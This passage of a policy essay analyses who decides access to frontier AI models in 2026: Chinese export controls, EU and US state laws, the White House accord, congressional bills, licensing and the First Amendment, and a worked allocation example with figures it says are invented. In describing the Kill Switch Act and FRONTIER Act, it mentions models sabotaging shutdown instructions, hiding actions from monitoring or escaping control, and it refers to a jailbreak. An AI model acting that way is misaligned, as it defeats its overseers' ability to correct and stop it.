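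InfoCom puts the funding at €200 million until the end of the EU's current budget period. That is about twice the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic alone promised to Glasswing's participants. The EU money can pay for testing and repairs but is far too little to build a rival to Mythos.

### Chinese models as an alternative supply

Chinese open-weight models are the option companies can adopt fastest. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) reports that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, more than for any other model family on Hugging Face. Luong describes a loop in which low prices and open weights attract users, whose improvements attract more users.

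A foreign company that downloads Qwen avoids both of Farrell and Newman's effects for that copy. It still has to test the model for hidden weaknesses, and no test can rule them all out. Attackers can also use the same model. In October, CrowdStrike researchers said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

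The United States restricts government use of Chinese models. In early 2025 the Navy, NASA and the state of Texas told staff not to use DeepSeek on official devices or for official work. Congress then ordered the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems in the defence authorisation law for 2026. These limits don't apply to a factory in Brazil that does no business with the US government, but a foreign supplier to the Pentagon would have to be more careful about which models it uses.

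China may now restrict the supply of models as well. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and others in July 2026 to discuss limiting overseas access to advanced models, both closed and open. On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that developers would need permission to export a model's core technology if the model is trained on "important data" and either has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max meet the size threshold.

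The scope of China's proposed export controls is uncertain. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes model size as a separate ground for control, which would cover large models whatever their training data, and also describes a threshold for the computing used in training. The draft also bans some exports outright. These include AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

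China's proposed export controls would exempt technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The exemption would cover copies of today's open models but not models that are still unpublished, and it is unclear how freely developers could release the weights of those models for the first time. The ministry promises streamlined licensing for open-source exports. In early December the proposal was still a draft, but a temporary rule already required exporters to register exports of the listed technologies.

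The draft would still let foreigners use restricted models through apps and online services. This makes sense for Beijing, because it keeps the customers and protects the technology. But companies in a country trying to escape dependence on a foreign host might lose the downloads that made Chinese models attractive, and be left with a service that China could later monitor or withdraw. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

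Developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive. BOFIT (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland's research institute, notes that China's AI industry earns weak profits because its open-model strategy relies largely on future revenue. Foreign users could therefore lose access to later versions even if the government never refused a licence.

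### Does restriction protect the American lead?

Supporters of restriction want to keep the strongest cyber capabilities from adversaries while American defenders repair their systems. Critics reply that restriction encourages customers to look for other suppliers. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Fortune (2026) that the June ban was "a great move for China". Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues that Washington needs to keep its allies' support and maintain trust in American AI to stay ahead.

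OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Agenda Digitale's *Piano d'azione cyber e AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in late June and early July OpenRouter users ran about five times as many tokens through Chinese frontier models as through American ones. At the start of the year, the Chinese models had been far behind.

The surge began in May, before the directive and before Fable 5 existed, so the ban probably didn't start it. Low prices and better Chinese models are a likelier explanation, although the ban may have added to the trend. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who like to compare models, and its count excludes everyone who buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Token counts also don't measure revenue, since people tend to give bulk work to the cheapest model.

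Experience with cloud computing suggests that customers can worry for years about depending on a provider without leaving it. EUalive reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google still control more than 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers' share has stagnated at about 15%. Switching providers is slow and expensive. Governments have started to act, though. In April the European Commission awarded contracts worth up to €180 million to European-led cloud groups. This fits Farrell and Newman's expectation that a state that uses a chokepoint keeps its power for now but gives others a reason to build around it.

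An earlier cut-off shows that the effect of losing access depends mostly on who makes the best substitute. The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025) reports that Chinese programmers turned to open models when OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. Those were mostly Meta's at the time, so the American restriction sent users to another American company. By 2026 the most popular open models were Chinese, which made a similar restriction more likely to help a foreign rival.

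The American lead is probably safest in advanced help with exploits, the capability that most worried Washington. A customer who leaves Claude can find a Chinese model that writes ordinary code cheaply, but Tencent and Moonshot are now also reducing the advanced help their models give with exploits.

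## What rules limit those who decide on access?

In 2026, few rules limited when a company or an official could deny someone access to a model, so refusing a French engineer, a rural hospital or a small security firm usually broke no rule. Four questions help to compare the existing rules with the ones legislators have proposed: who decides, by what published standard, who learns of the decision, and who can appeal.

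The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic does badly on most of them, since Commerce had no published standard for model access and told only Anthropic. Developers do somewhat better in their own vetting programmes because they publish eligibility rules, but a rejected applicant cannot appeal to anyone outside the company.

### Laws in Europe and three US states

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission published powers to take a general-purpose AI model off the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough or if it suspects a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. It can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to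 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's courts can cancel or change the fine.

These powers determine whether a model may be sold in Europe. They don't let the Commission make Anthropic supply Mythos to a Spanish hospital, and they would not have helped Europeans in June, after the US government had taken the models away.

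The trade publication The Paypers (2026) compares the laws that three US states have passed on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, imposes similar duties and also requires independent audits of safety compliance.

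New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the law probably works more through publicity than through fines.

None of these duties governs whom a developer gives access to. A company could reserve its best model for its own investors and still comply, as long as it published its framework and reports, passed its audit and disclosed incidents on time. Toh and Jain found the same gap in developers' frameworks and in government rules based on computing power, which set duties that grow with a model's capability but barely address who may use it.

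*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This accurately describes the state laws, which let developers write their own frameworks, but it is less accurate for the EU, where developers of models with systemic risk have a legal duty to assess and reduce that risk.

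### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, but it now has deadlines. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set them, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

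Outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. Judging the audit will be harder, because the company hires the auditor and the announced milestones don't include publishing the findings. The milestones also cover what models do but don't mention how companies choose their users, so a company could meet every deadline and still refuse a hospital access without giving a reason.

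### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would create a public procedure for the kind of order that Anthropic received in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a model materially contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving someone help with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

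The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days before completing the finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive every order.

These rules would have changed the dispute over Fable 5. Commerce would have had to explain how the jailbreak threatened 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The bill counts help with a weapon only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", so Anthropic's main defence, that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same flaws, would have become a central legal question. Anthropic would also have had a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to allow it. The bill makes its own procedure the only way to restrict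 a model over imminent catastrophic risk, so officials couldn't have sent an export-control letter on those grounds. They could still have sent one for a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

An appeal under the bill would do little for a developer unless it were decided quickly. By Epoch AI's count, the median top-ranked AI model stays first for about seven weeks, so a 45-day provisional order could last for nearly all of a developer's lead, even if a court later found the order unjustified.

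The government can also avoid the bill's safeguards by asking a company to restrict a model instead of ordering it to. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI agreed, so there was no order for a court to review. Conner, of the Center for American Progress, wants his proposed disclosure and court review to apply whenever an administration acts to restrict a model, including an open-weight one, whatever legal authority it uses. His proposal would cover more cases than the bill, though a law would need careful wording to catch a request that a company accepts under pressure. He would perhaps also let Congress override a restriction, but this would be hard to do because Congress generally has to pass a law to undo an executive decision, and the president could veto it.

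Trahan has since been reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns who gets early access.

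The bill's prospects are uncertain. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

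The AI Kill Switch Act addresses a different danger. It would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the triggers, which include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct nobody intended. Any order would have to be proportionate, so officials might start by disabling a single capability. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

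Most of these triggers concern a model escaping human control. A criminal who jailbreaks a model to attack a bank wouldn't clearly activate any of them, so the bill would do less about dual-use capabilities than the FRONTIER Act. It would do more for ordinary users in one respect, because the developer would have to notify those affected where possible. The developer could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

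The table applies the four questions to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Published standard | Who learns of the decision | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company access programmes | The developer | Eligibility rules, with wide discretion | The applicant | No outside appeal |
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | The National Security Agency sets the threshold; the government and the developer choose early partners | None; the framework is unpublished and the benchmark is classified | Participating companies | The order creates no right to appeal |
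| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Yes, in the Act | The developer; trade secrets stay confidential | The developer, in the EU's courts |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | The developer decides on access | The developer's own safety framework | The public sees frameworks, but not decisions on applicants | No route for a rejected applicant |
| White House accord | The companies | Minimum control standards due by 31 January 2027 | Auditors and board committees | Nobody |
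| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it | The developer and Congress | The developer, at a hearing and then in court |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A list of incidents | The developer, and affected users where possible | The developer, to the secretary and then in court |
| Conner's proposal | The president, temporarily | For Congress to write | Disclosure required; recipients not specified | The developer, in court; Congress might override |

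Where a right to appeal exists, only the developer has it. A hospital that OpenAI turns away, or a security firm that loses a model because of a government order, cannot appeal under any of these arrangements. Competition law might help a customer in an extreme case, but US courts rarely force a company to deal with a customer it doesn't want.

### The case against a licence

Neither bill would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Anthropic has proposed something closer to a licence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan as a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI called for mandatory tests in June, but under its plan the government couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline.

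Delay is the most practical objection. A licensing office needs agreed tests and enough skilled people to run them, and the US government's testing centre is small and has little money. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for each of its first sets of rules. In 2026, OpenAI's best models took less time than that to go from failing every run on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network to succeeding in every run. A rule based on what the earlier model could do might have been out of date before it took effect.

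A deadline like OpenAI's prevents endless delay, but an understaffed office would then let models through untested. Without a deadline, the same office would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, including models that defenders need.

Licensing can also suit the companies it is meant to restrain. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best, usually a leading developer. Under OpenAI's plan, the agency would develop its tests with the companies being tested. A start-up would have to pay for those tests and audits just as it began to compete at the frontier. To limit this burden on start-ups, the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Khan proposes public consultation and written reasons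 for each change to the standards, which would make regulatory capture harder but add to the delay.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says the government is more likely to misuse a power to shut models down than to stop an emergency with it. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety", when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. The events of June give some support to his first worry, but his second is weaker because competition hasn't reliably kept standards up. ARI says each of the three leading developers weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, when there was no outside standard to stop them.

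### Controlling publication

A US licensing requirement would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it, and posting it online could count as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. A federal court sided with him in 1996, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals judges objected that the rules applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials almost unlimited discretion, and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

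The ruling covered source code, which people write and read, but didn't extend the same protection to object code, the version a computer runs. It isn't binding today, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to hear the case again and the government then relaxed its rules. In a similar case, Junger v. Daley, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should also consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it.

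*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these cases to AI and argues that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which resemble object code and which nobody can read as an argument. Someone who wanted to publish weights could reply that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so its useful and expressive parts can't be separated. The courts haven't settled the question.

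The strength of a First Amendment claim depends on what the government restricts. Banning a research paper on how to train a dangerous model would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A developer of open weights would have a more doubtful claim. A limit on who may use a hosted model restricts a service, although Mark and Scher think that what people write with a model is probably protected as their own speech. A rule that cut people off from a general chatbot could therefore raise free speech questions that a rule on exploit-writing might not.

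Mark and Scher expect the courts to accept a licensing requirement for model releases if Congress clearly authorises it. They favour such restrictions, so their prediction calls for some caution. But the Supreme Court has allowed licensing of speech under strict conditions. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 case about film censorship, it required the censor to decide quickly, get prompt court review and bear the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act has time limits, court review and the same burden of proof. A secret standard with no appeal looks much more like the rules that Bernstein challenged. The government's best defence of its unpublished framework may be that it is voluntary, since a developer that agreed to a delay would struggle to prove that anyone had restrained it.

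### Fifty early places

Even a lawful licence wouldn't determine who should use a model first. Suppose a developer has 50 early places for a model that finds software flaws. It has filled 48, and four applicants want the last two:

- A large bank writes much of its own software and employs hundreds of security engineers.
- A rural hospital network has old systems, a tiny technical staff and software that belongs to its suppliers.
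- A volunteer maintains an open-source library that runs on a billion devices.
- The cyber agency of a US ally protects that country's public services.

Toh and Jain would decide access to the strongest models by legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. They don't say how to weigh these for competing applicants. A developer might also consider who can pay. Each criterion could plausibly rank the four like this:

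| Criterion | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need, judged by lack of other protection | Hospital network | Maintainer | Ally | Bank |
| Need, judged by how many people an attack would hurt | Maintainer | Ally | Bank | Hospital network |
| Ability to patch | Bank | Maintainer | Ally | Hospital network |
| Security of the access | Bank | Ally | Maintainer | Hospital network |
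| Payment | Bank | Ally | Hospital network | Maintainer |

The hospital network could rank first or last, depending on what "need" means. Anthropic leaned towards the second meaning when it expanded Project Glasswing. A developer could publish a rule that prioritizes "need" and still choose almost anyone, so a published rule has to define its terms.

Adding up the ranks would be a mistake, because a place does little good if nobody can fix what the model finds. A better estimate multiplies the damage at stake by the extra share of flaws the applicant would close in time, then subtracts the expected harm from a leak:

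net benefit = damage at stake × (share closed with a place − share closed without one) − chance of a leak × harm from a leak

The following numbers are invented and assume that a leak to an attacker would cause $2 billion in harm.

| Applicant | Damage at stake | Closed without a place | Closed with a place | Chance of a leak | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $200m | 50% | 80% | 0.5% | $50m |
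| Hospital network | $100m | 5% | 15% | 3% | −$50m |
| Maintainer | $500m | 5% | 30% | 2% | $85m |
| Ally | $400m | 10% | 40% | 1% | $100m |

The ally and the maintainer get the places. If the developer had counted everything each applicant would fix with a place, including what the applicant would have fixed without one, the bank would have come first with $150 million and the ally second with $140 million. Counting this way makes it easy to overvalue an obviously capable applicant.

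The answer also depends on whose losses count. If officials helping to choose partners under Executive Order 14409 ignored damage outside the United States, the ally's figure would drop to −$20 million, the bank would take its place, and the ally would have no way to learn why.

Some of the best uses of the places aren't among the four applications. If the developer paid an engineer to help the maintainer, and this raised the share of flaws closed from 30% to 60%, the benefit would grow by $150 million, three times what the bank's place is worth. The hospital network would be safer if the company that makes its records software had a place instead of the network itself.

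A fair procedure for the remaining places would publish the definitions and weights in advance, give each rejected applicant a written reason, and let someone outside the developer hear appeals. Toh and Jain suggest that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, set the conditions of access. Publishing every partner's name could help attackers choose targets, but the developer could still report how many places went to each industry and country. If the head start lasts four months, an applicant who wins an appeal after two months gets only half of it, so the developer should keep a few of the 50 places open for appeals, which should be decided within days.
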